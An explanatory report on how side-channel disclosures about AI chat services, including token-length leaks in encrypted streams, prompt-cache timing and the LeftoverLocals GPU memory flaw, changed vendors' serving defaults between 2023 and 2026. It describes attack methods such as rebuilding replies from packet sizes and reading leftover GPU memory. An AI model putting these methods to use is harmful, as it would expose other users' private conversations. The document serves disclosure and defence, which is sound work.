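# How side-channel disclosures changed AI serving defaults, 2023 to 2026

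## How a shared AI service can leak, and what counts as a change of default

A side channel is a way to learn secret data from a by-product of computing, such as the time a task takes or the size of a message, without reading the data itself. Cryptographers have long studied side channels in hardware, where a chip's power use or timing can reveal a secret key. Services that run large language models also have side channels, because they send answers in small pieces and many customers share the same machines. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups showed that an outsider could use packet sizes, response times or uncleared graphics memory to learn something about other people's prompts or the model's answers. Vendors' responses ranged from fixing the problem for every customer to adding a sentence to the documentation.

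For most users, the important part of such a response is the serving default, which is how a model service or its hardware behaves when the customer changes no settings. A customer who hasn't heard of a leak won't look for the setting that closes it, so an opt-in fix mainly protects people who already knew about the problem.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant about a rash. The browser connects to the vendor's server using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. The browser and server agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything they send. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prompt usually travels as a single message. The server then passes the prompt to a running copy of the model.

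The model first processes the whole prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments. It then generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far. Because this is slow for a large model, most chat services stream the reply, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), often on machines that also handle requests from other tenants, meaning other customers of the same service.

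Text can leak from this route in three places. On the network, an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can measure the encrypted pieces of the reply. At the service, another customer with an ordinary account can measure how soon an answer begins. On the GPU, someone who can run a program on the same chip may be able to read what the previous program left in memory.

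### Encryption hides the words but not their length

The ciphers in modern TLS can encrypt data of any size without rounding it up. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, state the consequence as a formula:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Encryption adds a small constant overhead, C, to the length of a message. Adding one letter to the message therefore makes its encrypted form one byte longer, and anyone watching the traffic can see the difference.

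Weiss and colleagues explain tokens with the sentence "I have an itchy rash", which has five tokens. A word's token normally includes the space before it. As a worked example, suppose packaging and encryption together add 100 bytes to every message (an invented figure).

| | I | have | an | itchy | rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with leading space | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Encrypted size if each message holds one token | 101 | 105 | 103 | 106 | 105 |
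| Encrypted size if each message holds the whole reply so far | 101 | 106 | 109 | 115 | 120 |

When each message carries one token, an eavesdropper can subtract 100 from each message's size to get the token's length. Some services instead resend the whole reply so far with every new token, but this still reveals the lengths, because each message is larger than the last by the length of the new token.

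Lengths alone are not enough to recover the words. Weiss and colleagues consider the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so nearly 800,000 sentences are possible. The leak became practical to exploit because a language model trained on sequences of lengths can pick out the likely sentences, and because a classifier can sometimes recognize the topic of a conversation without recovering any words.

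None of this breaks TLS. Rescorla (2026) writes in the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, that the protocol does not hide the length of the data it transmits. It does let the sender pad a message by adding filler before encrypting it. In the example above, 105 bytes could then stand for "have", or for "an" and two characters of filler. But padding is optional, and Rescorla leaves when and how much to pad outside the scope of the standard. He also warns that strong defenses against traffic analysis will probably slow transmission and increase the amount of data sent. The Linux kernel's own TLS 1.3 code could not pad records at all when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding random padding in March 2026.

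The decision therefore falls to whoever runs the service. When Weiss and colleagues wrote, most vendors did not pad, compress or encode their traffic before encrypting it. Padding also does not change when the pieces arrive. McDonald and Bar Or use both sizes and timings, so a vendor can pad every message and still leak information.

### Cached prompts come back faster

For every token in a prompt, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it needs when it processes later tokens. In the models behind virtually all chat services, these numbers depend only on the token and those before it, so two prompts that open with the same words produce the same keys and values for that opening. A service that has stored them from the first prompt in a key-value cache can skip computing them for the second. This reuse, called prompt caching, shortens the time to first token, the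 delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the response.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, give a small example. Someone has sent "The quick brown fox jumps", and the service has cached it. A new prompt, "The quick brown fox runs", shares its first four words with the cached one and can produce a cache hit. "A quick brown fox jumps" differs at the first word and cannot, although four of its five words are the same. If T(x) is the time to first token for prompt x, and x₁ and x₂ are these two new prompts, then

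E[T(x₁)] < E[T(x₂)]

The E stands for an average, which reduces the noise that network delay and server load add to any single measurement. A customer can measure T without special access by requesting a one-token reply and timing the whole exchange.

If the service shares its cache between customers, a fast response suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. But the attacker has to guess that opening, and the guess has to be long. Gu and colleagues found that they could tell cache hits from misses no better than chance when the prompt, or the part it shared with the cached prompt, was short. They could not build a practical attack that extracts an unknown prompt token by token. One obstacle is that every test puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, so a second fast response is not evidence that somebody else sent the same text. An attack is more plausible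 when most of the prompt is predictable, as with a known form into which people enter private details.

How much a stranger can learn depends on the cache scope, the group within which the service shares cached prompts. If each user has a separate cache, a hit can come only from that user's own earlier prompts, so nothing leaks to anyone else. A workspace scope is wider and covers a subdivision of a customer's account, such as one team or project. An organization scope is wider still and covers everyone under one customer's account. Gu and colleagues see a slight risk in sharing across an organization, for instance if an employee tests guesses about what the chief executive has been asking, but the organization's owner at least decides who belongs to it. The widest scope covers all customers, so any account holder can test guesses about anyone's prompts.

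Sharing a cache more widely produces more hits and saves more computing. Gu and colleagues argue that per-user caches would keep many of the benefits, because different users rarely write long prompts with the same opening. That seems right for free-form chat, but less convincing for a company application that puts the same long instructions before every employee's question, where sharing within the organization saves significant computing. Gu and colleagues also mention a compromise in which the provider delays responses to cached prompts so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save GPU time, but customers would lose the faster responses.

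### Data that one GPU program leaves for the next

GPU local memory is a small, fast store on the processor for values that a program needs repeatedly. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, one of the chips in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5 megabytes in total. GPUs generally finish one short program before starting the next, which may belong to a different user. On the affected chips, nothing reliably clears local memory in between. The second program can reserve a block of local memory, write nothing to it, and copy out whatever is already there. Such an attack program can take fewer than ten lines of code. If the earlier program was part of a language model, the leftover data can be enough to reconstruct the model's reply.

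The attacker reads the data itself, so this is not a side channel in the strict sense. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes it as a failure to isolate one process's memory from another process. It is still comparable to the length and timing leaks, because clearing memory reduces performance somewhat, as padding and narrow cache scopes do, and customers are badly placed to do it themselves. Trail of Bits suggests that users could rewrite their GPU programs to overwrite local memory with zeros before finishing, but the code is often deep inside other people's libraries, and a compiler may delete the extra instructions as useless.

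### How researchers report a leak

Researchers who find such a flaw normally tell the vendors privately and publish after an agreed or announced delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. They can write to each company directly, as Gu and colleagues did, or go through a coordinator, which is useful when one flaw affects many manufacturers. In the process described in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the researcher files a report, and CERT/CC checks it and decides whether to take the case. It can decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time. If it accepts, it tries to contact the vendor and plans to publish a note 45 days later, or on another date negotiated with the researcher.

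Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC acknowledges that 45 days can be a tough deadline for a large organization, but argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must publish on their own to force vendors to act. Delays in this field have been longer than 45 days. Gu and colleagues gave providers 60 days and then waited longer, and Trail of Bits allowed 125 days.

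These dates make it possible to measure response lag, the time from the day a vendor learns of a leak to the day its fix is in use. The starting date needs care because CERT/CC's policy counts its 45 days from the initial report, while its process overview counts them from the first attempt to contact the vendor, who may not answer for some time.

Many disclosed flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog. The uncleared GPU memory flaw, for example, is CVE-2023-4969. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe the catalog as a voluntary, international effort. Authorized bodies assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors that do so for their own products. CERT/CC assigns a number when no affected vendor has that authority, when a vendor declines, or when a flaw spans several vendors and responsibility is unclear.

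For a hosted service, a CVE number may be the only lasting public trace of a flaw. The operator can change its own servers without asking customers to install anything, so it can make a quiet fix, a change with no public statement naming the leak it closes. Under the current CVE rules, a numbering authority cannot refuse a number merely because the product is a cloud service or an AI system. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud had decided to issue numbers for critical flaws even when customers need to do nothing, with a tag indicating that no action is needed. It also mentioned a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, with rewards of up to $100,000.

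### Four outcomes

Gu and colleagues report that at least five providers made changes after their disclosure. Their examples are disabling cache sharing between organizations and updating documentation. Only the first changes anything for a customer who reads neither the research nor the documentation. A vendor's response can have any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the vendor does | Position of a customer who changes nothing |
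|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | Pads every streamed message, say, with no setting to stop it | Protected |
| On with an opt-out | Pads every message unless a developer turns padding off | Protected |
| Opt-in | Offers a setting that separates one customer's cache from the rest | Exposed |
| Documentation only | Describes the cache scope and leaves it as it is | Exposed |

"Protected" here means only that the fix is active. A weak fix can be on for everyone.

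The person who chooses a setting is often not the person at risk. A developer who turns off padding to save bandwidth does so for every user of the application, and those users will probably never know. With hardware, a chip maker can release a patch for all its customers, but the patch protects a phone only after the phone's manufacturer distributes it and the owner installs it.

Documenting how a cache is shared can help customers even if the provider changes nothing else. A company that knows its provider shares a cache across an organization can set up separate organizations for groups of employees who should not learn about each other's work. Documentation can also affect whether sharing counts as a security vulnerability. Gu and colleagues detected organization-wide caches at OpenAI and Anthropic but did not treat them as vulnerabilities, because both companies had documented them.

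## Uncleared GPU memory: the LeftoverLocals disclosure, from September 2023

On September 8, 2023, the security company Trail of Bits told CERT/CC that graphics chips from several manufacturers let one program read what another had left in local memory. Tyler Sorensen, who worked there and was an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had discovered the flaw. The company named it LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). Some manufacturers shipped updates that closed the leak on the devices that received them, while AMD built a protection but left it switched off.

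### Testing for leftover data

Trail of Bits tested for the leak with two short programs, a writer and a listener. The writer fills the GPU's local memory with a known value, such as 123, and the listener then copies out the memory's contents. If the copy reliably contains 123, the chip leaks. The two programs can be different apps on a phone, or they can run on a server under different users or in separate containers, which are software packages meant to keep programs apart.

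The listener found the writer's value on hardware from three of the seven manufacturers tested. The affected devices Trail of Bits lists are three from Apple (an iPhone 12 Pro, a third-generation iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air), two phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips, and three AMD processors. Academic researchers had already found similar leaks on NVIDIA chips but had not looked at what the leaks meant for machine learning.

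Vulkan, a widely used industry standard for programming GPUs, already prohibited this behavior. Its specification requires chip makers to uphold any guarantee by the operating system that one process can't read another's memory. Trail of Bits concluded that several platforms clearly violated this rule, and it knew of no portable test suite that would have caught the violation.

### Reconstructing a model's reply

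For the demonstration, Trail of Bits acted as both victim and attacker on one AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card. The victim used llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models locally, to chat with WizardLM, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker ran a listener as a separate process.

Each GPU call could leak about 5.5 megabytes, essentially all of the card's local memory. The model has about 33 layers, so a single query leaked about 181 megabytes. This is much less than the model uses, since many individual layers involve hundreds of megabytes of data. The attacker therefore worked in two steps.

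The attacker first identified the model. At each layer, the listener could capture about 2.5 megabytes of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. A whole pass through the model yielded about 80 megabytes, enough to match the weights against publicly available models. The attacker could then download the complete model.

The second step was to recover the reply. A language model's last layer multiplies a large matrix of weights by a short list of numbers computed from the conversation so far, and the result determines the next token. In this model the matrix was about 128 megabytes, too much to steal, but the attacker already had it from the download. The list was about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted into local memory and the listener could copy all of it. The attacker recognized the list by its size and the zeros on either side, multiplied it by the downloaded matrix, and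 got the victim's next token. Repeating this for every token reproduced the reply.

The copy had some errors. If the GPU ran the listener at the wrong moment, a token could go missing or appear twice. Sometimes the attacker recovered a related word, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. But the stolen text was easily good enough to follow the conversation.

The attacker must run code on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it, although this normally requires no special privileges. The attacker must also obtain the victim's model, so the method as demonstrated would not work against a model whose weights are secret. Trail of Bits also replaced one of llama.cpp's own routines with a more conventional version that keeps the whole list in local memory. It says more complicated algebra could achieve the same result without this change, but it did not demonstrate that. The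 experiment is therefore strong evidence that the hardware leaks enough to expose a conversation, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could attack an unmodified copy of llama.cpp.

Phones were harder to attack. Trail of Bits could not keep a listener running in the background while another app used the GPU, so the attacker's app had to run side by side with the victim's or swap places with it quickly. Web pages appeared to be safe because WebGPU, the browser interface that gives pages access to local memory, first sets that memory to a known value. A victim would have little chance of noticing a successful attack, because systems don't log reads of uninitialized GPU memory and the listener barely slows the machine.

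### From the first report to publication

CERT/CC acknowledged the report on September 11, 2023, and set a preliminary publication date of December 11, which gave vendors about twice CERT/CC's usual 45 days. AMD acknowledged the disclosure on September 14 and Qualcomm on September 15. A week later, the coordinators shared the report with the Khronos Group, the industry body that maintains Vulkan and OpenCL, another GPU programming standard. NVIDIA replied on September 29 that the flaw did not affect its devices.

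Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined the disclosure later. Vendors asked for more time, and on November 22 Trail of Bits moved publication to January 16, 2024. That was 130 days after its first report to CERT/CC, though the company counted 125.

Several responses came in the last week. On January 11, Trail of Bits learned that Qualcomm had a patch for some devices and that Google was about to update ChromeOS. Apple replied for the first time on January 13. On January 14, Google reported that the flaw also affected some GPUs designed by Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses its designs to chipmakers. Trail of Bits had tested one phone with an Imagination GPU and found only zeros.

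### Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination

Apple fixed some devices without announcing it. When Trail of Bits repeated its test on January 10, the iPad Air no longer leaked, but the M2 MacBook Air still did. The new iPhone 15 did not appear to leak. Three days later, Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes. In its statement to CERT/CC, Apple named the same two processors but did not mention the iPad, the M2 or any older device. Trail of Bits never received a list of the patches Apple had deployed.

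Apple therefore seems to have patched the iPad quietly. But the owner of an M2 laptop or an older iPhone could not tell from Apple's statement whether a fix existed, was coming, or would require buying a new device. It is also impossible to calculate how long Apple took to respond, because there is no public date for the fix on any particular model.

Qualcomm was more open, but its fix, version 2.07 of its GPU firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip itself), closed the leak on only some devices. Trail of Bits warned that others might still be vulnerable. GCVE's *BDU:2024-00388*, an entry in a vulnerability database, associates version 2.07 with one GPU, the Adreno a630. Qualcomm told Trail of Bits that it was providing security updates to its customers and encouraged phone owners to install them "as they become available from their device makers". The patch dated January 11 was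 therefore for manufacturers, and phones would have received it later.

Imagination Technologies supplies chip makers with a driver development kit, the software they need to run its GPUs. The company lists every version up to and including 23.2 as vulnerable and says the fix changes the user-mode drivers and the firmware. Chip makers received the corrected version, 23.3, in December 2023, before publication and about three months after the first report to CERT/CC.

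### Google's updates, and the vendors that reported no leak

Google could protect Chromebook owners more directly because it distributes their operating system. It told Trail of Bits that the January updates would include mitigations for both AMD and Qualcomm chips. Vulners' *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (2024), a copy of Google's notice of January 16, lists the fix in version 120.0.6099.235. *Long Term Support Channel Update for ChromeOS* (Nallari, 2024) reports that organizations using the slower long-term support version got it two days later. It rates the fix as high-severity and mentions no setting for users to change. Chromebooks with AMD graphics had a mitigation nearly four months before AMD began to release its own.

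Google's position on Android is less clear. CERT/CC lists the Android Open Source Project, the public code that Android phones run on, as affected, but gives no status for Google's own products.

CERT/CC lists three chip makers as unaffected, based on different kinds of evidence. NVIDIA's development teams investigated and found no problem, and Trail of Bits saw only zeros when it tested a GeForce RTX 4070. Trail of Bits suggests that the earlier research on NVIDIA chips may have prompted NVIDIA to clear GPU memory. Intel never replied to Trail of Bits, so the public evidence for its chips is mainly a test on a small desktop computer, which also returned zeros.

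On two Google Pixel phones and a Samsung tablet with Arm GPUs, the listener read nonzero data but never the writer's value. Arm examined the results and told CERT/CC that the data came from the listener's own process, which had reused its memory. Trail of Bits accepted this explanation.

### What AMD's new mode does

AMD had no fix ready on January 16, when it first published its security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024). The company told Trail of Bits that its devices were still vulnerable and that it was investigating mitigations. According to a bug report opened that month (Debian, 2024), AMD expected to start releasing mitigations at the beginning of March. The rollout began in May, about eight months after AMD acknowledged the disclosure.

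AMD released a new operating mode for the GPU. In the current bulletin, AMD says that the mode prevents processes from running in parallel and clears registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on. This description omits local memory, where the leak was. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that when the mode is on, a small program called a cleaner shader erases both the registers and the local data store, AMD's name for local memory, before the GPU moves on to another process.

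AMD's bulletin does not explain why clearing the memory also requires running processes one at a time, but an earlier attempt at a fix suggests that clearing protects the data only if no other process can run first. Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each computation, using a separate program that waited in the same queue as other programs. Trail of Bits pointed out that a listener queued between the victim's program and the clearing program could read the data before the clearing program erased it.

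Local memory is also harder to clear when programs run simultaneously. Erasing all of it when one program finishes would destroy data the other is still using, but waiting until both finish might let one read what the other left behind. If the processes take turns, the GPU can erase everything between turns.

The mode also slows the GPU because processes must take turns. Two programs that each need half of a GPU for ten seconds would finish in ten seconds if they ran side by side. Running one after the other, they take twenty, and half of the chip sits idle throughout. AMD expects the slowdown to depend on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel, with a smaller additional slowdown from the clearing itself, but it gives no measurements. A GPU that runs only one process would lose little speed, but it also has no second process to protect against. The mode therefore causes the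 largest slowdown on shared machines, where the protection is most needed. This bears on the later question of why vendors make fixes optional when they reduce performance.

### A fix that is off by default

AMD states that the mode "is not enabled by default and needs to be set by an administrator". On Linux, the administrator enables it by writing a 1 to a control file named enforce_isolation. Some GPUs can be divided into partitions that work like separate smaller chips, each with its own isolation setting. In the kernel documentation's example, isolation is on for the first and third of four partitions. Administrators can also run the cleaner by hand, for instance each time somebody logs out of a shared workstation.

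AMD reworked the setting in 2025 but left it off by default. Deucher (2025), in *[PATCH 3/3] drm/amdgpu*, a proposed change to AMD's Linux driver from the engineer who maintains it, introduced a default value of -1, labeled "auto", which the code treats the same as 0, or disabled. A value of 1 turns on the full protection and limits the GPU to one compute process at a time. A value of 2 selects "legacy" isolation, which neither makes processes take turns nor clears their memory, so an administrator could enable a form of "isolation" and still leave the GPU open to LeftoverLocals. The "auto" value would allow AMD to turn the protection on for some chips later, but this patch does not do so for any.

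AMD's response is opt-in. This is reasonable for a gaming PC whose owner trusts every program on it, but harder to defend for data-center chips, where a cloud provider may control the setting for all its customers.

### Which AMD products got the mode, and when

The Instinct series is AMD's line of data-center GPUs for AI and scientific computing. The bulletin separates two situations. In the first, the two programs run in different virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let several customers share one physical server. In the second, they run in the same virtual machine or directly on the server.

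| Instinct model | Between virtual machines | Within one machine |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Host driver, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 with new firmware, June 9, 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |

ROCm is AMD's software for running computations on its GPUs. Owners of the older MI25 and MI100, and of several Radeon PRO data center cards, have to ask AMD's engineers or support staff what is available.

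Among the Instinct parts in the table, the May 2024 date applies only to virtual machines sharing an MI300X. The equivalent fix for the MI210 came 21 months after Trail of Bits' first report. The open-source Linux driver also gained the mode in stages. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reported that the first patches supported two chip generations used in Instinct accelerators, with others to follow. The mode's documentation was ready for review only in November 2024, as Deucher (2024), in *[PATCH] drm/amdgpu* shows.

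Driver updates for consumer cards took even longer. The Windows driver for the Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card used in the demonstration, is dated June 5, 2025. When AMD last revised the bulletin, on July 18, 2025, it was still aiming to release drivers for the older RX 5000 and 6000 series that October.

AMD revised the bulletin 11 times, and the revision history shows some of the delay. On October 30, 2024, the company changed its target dates. On November 7, it changed the planned driver version from 24.x to 25.x, which suggests that a release intended for 2024 had slipped to 2025. Other revisions corrected the list of products, removing one family of Ryzen processors that was unaffected and adding others. Progress was slow, but customers can at least follow it in the bulletin, and Apple published nothing comparable.

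The driver patches themselves were less informative. When AMD extended the cleaner to a group of integrated laptop graphics chips, Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* said it was unclear whether the reason was a vulnerability, a worried customer or something else.

### Linux distributions

Most Linux users get drivers and firmware from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian, not directly from AMD, and the distributions had trouble working out what to ship. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. In July 2024 it listed the firmware package as "Vulnerable, fix deferred" on all seven releases it tracked, from 14.04 to 24.10. An Ubuntu maintainer explained that the team had assigned the flaw to that package until it learned more, because nobody yet knew whether AMD's new mode would arrive as firmware.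 CVELogic's *CVE-2023-4969*, which collects data from several trackers, still listed seven deferred releases in June 2026.

A Debian firmware package from June 2024 contains a fix, but Debian chose to ignore the flaw in version 12 and not to issue a security advisory for version 11, according to exploitDog's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), a copy of Debian's tracker. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed version 11 as affected in November 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969* recommends AMD's latest driver.

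These labels do not reliably show whether a particular computer is safe. Phoronix explains that the GPU's firmware runs the cleaner, while the control file belongs to the driver in the Linux kernel. A computer needs suitable versions of both, and then an administrator has to turn the mode on. A machine with a "fixed" firmware package can still leak, because installing the package does not turn the mode on. A "deferred" label on the firmware also does not show whether the machine's owner has installed AMD's own driver and switched on the mode.

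### Hosted services

For people who use language models through a website or a paid interface, the flaw matters only if the service's GPU also runs somebody else's code. The risk arises when a host rents parts of one GPU to several tenants, and one tenant runs a model while another runs a listener. A customer cannot mount the attack just by sending prompts, because a prompt does not let them run a program on the GPU.

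Trail of Bits thought this unlikely at the largest cloud providers. It expected companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to give each customer a whole GPU or to use technology that physically partitions GPUs. But it had no conclusive evidence, because the providers publish little about how these systems work. It had seen the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers. Sorensen told CERT/CC that he and his colleagues believed many machine-learning systems in data centers might be affected.

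AMD's table gives some reason to doubt that virtual machines were a sufficient barrier. AMD would have had little need to issue a fix for leaks between virtual machines sharing an MI300X or MI210 if that setup had already kept each customer's local memory separate. The table does not show that any cloud provider rented out these chips that way.

Microsoft's response to CERT/CC is the closest thing to a public statement from a major cloud host. Microsoft wrote that the behavior was "by design" and that it had closed the case. It did not say which product it had examined or mention Azure. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with a statement that seems to accept that the behavior exists. Amazon is not on CERT/CC's vendor list, and Google is listed without a statement.

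It is therefore unknown which hosts shared vulnerable GPUs between customers in 2023, and which of them have since turned on AMD's mode. A host that gives every tenant a whole GPU could reasonably leave the mode off, but one that shares GPUs would expose its tenants by doing so, and outsiders could not tell the two apart. An administrator can read the current setting from the control file, but someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model would have to ask the host.

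## Token lengths in encrypted replies: the first padding fixes, March 2024

On March 14, 2024, two months after the GPU memory leak became public, Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University disclosed that someone watching encrypted chatbot traffic could often work out what a reply was about, and occasionally its exact words. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, fixed the flaw for all its customers and explained how. The researchers said OpenAI and Microsoft fixed it too, but neither company appears to have described its fix publicly. A year later, OpenAI's API was still sending messages whose sizes revealed the length of each token.

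### From message sizes to sentences

The eavesdropper first has to find the reply among the other traffic on the connection. The server's address and the network protocol narrow the search, and each service's traffic has a recognizable pattern. ChatGPT, for instance, began each reply with a fixed 4,200 bytes and ended it with a 71-byte jump in message size. In between, each message held the whole reply so far, so subtracting each message's size from the next one's gives the token lengths.

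Next, the attacker divides the list of lengths into rough sentences. A token one character long is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even the token for "a" normally includes a space. The attacker cuts the list at these marks and joins any piece shorter than ten tokens to the next one.

Weiss and colleagues treated turning token lengths into words as a translation problem. They took T5, an existing language model suited to translation, and added tokens to its vocabulary that stand for lengths. "I need more details about your rash." becomes _1 _5 _5 _8 _6 _5 _5 _1, and the model learns to translate such sequences back into text. They trained one copy on the openings of replies and another on the rest. The second copy also receives the previous guessed sentence, because a sentence about how to apply a cream, for example, makes some continuations much more likely than others. Each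 copy makes several guesses, and the attack keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

This works because chatbots reuse the same phrases. A recipe request tends to produce "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and a personal question produces a disclaimer about being a language model. The researchers trained on the first replies from about 570,000 published GPT-4 conversations. Training took roughly 12 days in total on an NVIDIA RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card. Training on ordinary text instead cut the success rate on opening sentences from about half to 5%. An attacker therefore needs samples of the target chatbot's style, which anyone can collect by opening an account.

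### What counted as a reconstruction

In the preprint they posted on the day of the disclosure, Weiss and colleagues reported that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Most news reports repeated these figures. In the final version, presented at USENIX Security that August, the figures are 27% and 53%. In both versions, the results apply to the first segment of a reply, roughly its opening sentence.

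The researchers scored each guess by its similarity in meaning to the original. A separate language model converted both sentences into lists of numbers, a and b, and the score was the cosine of the angle between them:

φ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The researchers counted guesses above 0.9 as accurate reconstructions and guesses above 0.5 as revealing the topic. They chose the lower cutoff by showing 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people and asking whether the guess revealed the content or topic of the original. Most said yes when the score was above about 0.5.

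The lower cutoff counts even loose guesses as successes. One original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function, and the attack guessed "sleep patterns" instead of "liver function". That guess passed with a score of 0.66, although an eavesdropper would have learned only that the user was asking about alcohol and health. Higher-scoring guesses can reveal far more. For a sentence about legal considerations for couples considering a divorce, the attack changed "important" to "potential" and "couples" to "someone", and scored 0.92.

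Across whole replies, the attack revealed the topic 38% of the time and produced an accurate reconstruction 9% of the time. About 1% of its guesses matched the reply character for character. On subjects missing from its training data, its success on opening sentences fell from 53% to 28%.

In *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot*, the security company Kaspersky doubts that the attack could reliably extract names, numbers or addresses. It also expects much weaker results in other languages, whose tokens are shorter and so less distinctive. Russian tokens, for example, are about 2.5 times shorter than English ones. This prediction is plausible, but Kaspersky did not test it, and Weiss and colleagues worked only in English. The evidence suggests that the leak is a serious risk to the privacy of a conversation's subject and a smaller risk to that of its exact wording.

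The researchers then tried the attack on real network traffic from four services. At busy times, some services held tokens back and sent several in one message, which the attacker sees as a single long token.

| Service | Topic inferred: no buffering / buffering | Accurate reconstruction: no buffering / buffering |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% / 36% | 16% / 14% |
| Assistants in OpenAI's marketplace | 53% / 50% | 26% / 23% |
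| OpenAI API | 18% / 18% | 5% / 5% |
| Microsoft Copilot in a browser | 41% / 30% | 17% / 6% |

These figures also cover only opening segments. The Copilot result is notable because the attack model had trained only on GPT-4 replies. OpenAI's API was the hardest target because it sent tokens in pairs, which matters for the later dispute over what OpenAI fixed.

### Why Gemini was not exposed

The preprint lists 16 services. Weiss and colleagues marked 11 as vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude, Cloudflare's Workers AI and the four above. They marked Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly vulnerable. They did not mark the other two, GitHub Copilot and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini), as vulnerable.

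Kaspersky attributes Gemini's exemption to its sending text in larger chunks, whereas most chatbots sent single tokens. An eavesdropper could measure the length of a chunk, but many different combinations of words have the same total length. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or measured about 18 to 56 tokens per message in newer Gemini models, which fits this explanation. They think providers that group tokens probably do so to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not as a defense, so Gemini's protection against this leak seems to have been unintended.

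### Three remedies and their costs

Weiss and colleagues proposed three remedies. A vendor can add random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth. It can send tokens in groups, which makes the reply appear in bursts. Or it can stop streaming and send the complete reply at once, which removes the sequence of token lengths but means the user sees nothing until the model finishes.

They did not measure these overheads, but *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) did for a related attack. The attack exploits speculative decoding, in which the service drafts several tokens with little computation and has the large model check them together. The number of tokens per message varies with the question. In the experiments, an eavesdropper used this variation to identify which of 50 questions a user had asked.

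| Defense | Reduction in the attack's accuracy | Size of each message's contents |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping tokens | Up to 50% | Unchanged |
| Random padding | 70% | Up to 8.7 times larger |
| Padding every message to one fixed size | 98% | 230 times larger |

The multiples look alarming partly because a token is so small. A token averages about 4.5 characters, so 230 times its size is roughly a kilobyte. That is trivial for one user, but a vendor has to send it for every message to every customer. On a Microsoft podcast, even the two discoverers of the later Whisper Leak attack described the cost of random padding differently. Bar Or said it costs more money but is worth it, while McDonald called it "extremely cheap" and expected no effect on the user's experience.

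Grouping tokens has probably become less noticeable to users since 2024. McDonald argued that models now generate text so quickly that readers would see no difference if tokens were sent ten at a time. But small groups are not enough to stop the attack. OpenAI's API was already sending tokens in pairs when Weiss and colleagues tested it, and they still inferred the topic of 18% of openings.

Random padding has limits too. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that recovered, on average, about 70% of the information in each conversation from services that had adopted defenses such as padding. No remedy protects traffic recorded before the vendor applied it, so an eavesdropper who saved a user's encrypted chats in 2023 could still run the attack on them today.

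### Cloudflare pads every message

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* appeared on March 14, 2024, the day of the public disclosure. The researchers had reported the flaw through the company's bug bounty program. Cloudflare brought together engineers and product managers, held a call with the researchers, and ran a test notebook they supplied.

Cloudflare reproduced the notebook's examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that an attacker can't check a guess against the real text, so a mostly wrong sentence may look as convincing as a nearly perfect one. It still judged the risks "not negligible" and chose random padding, the first remedy on the researchers' list.

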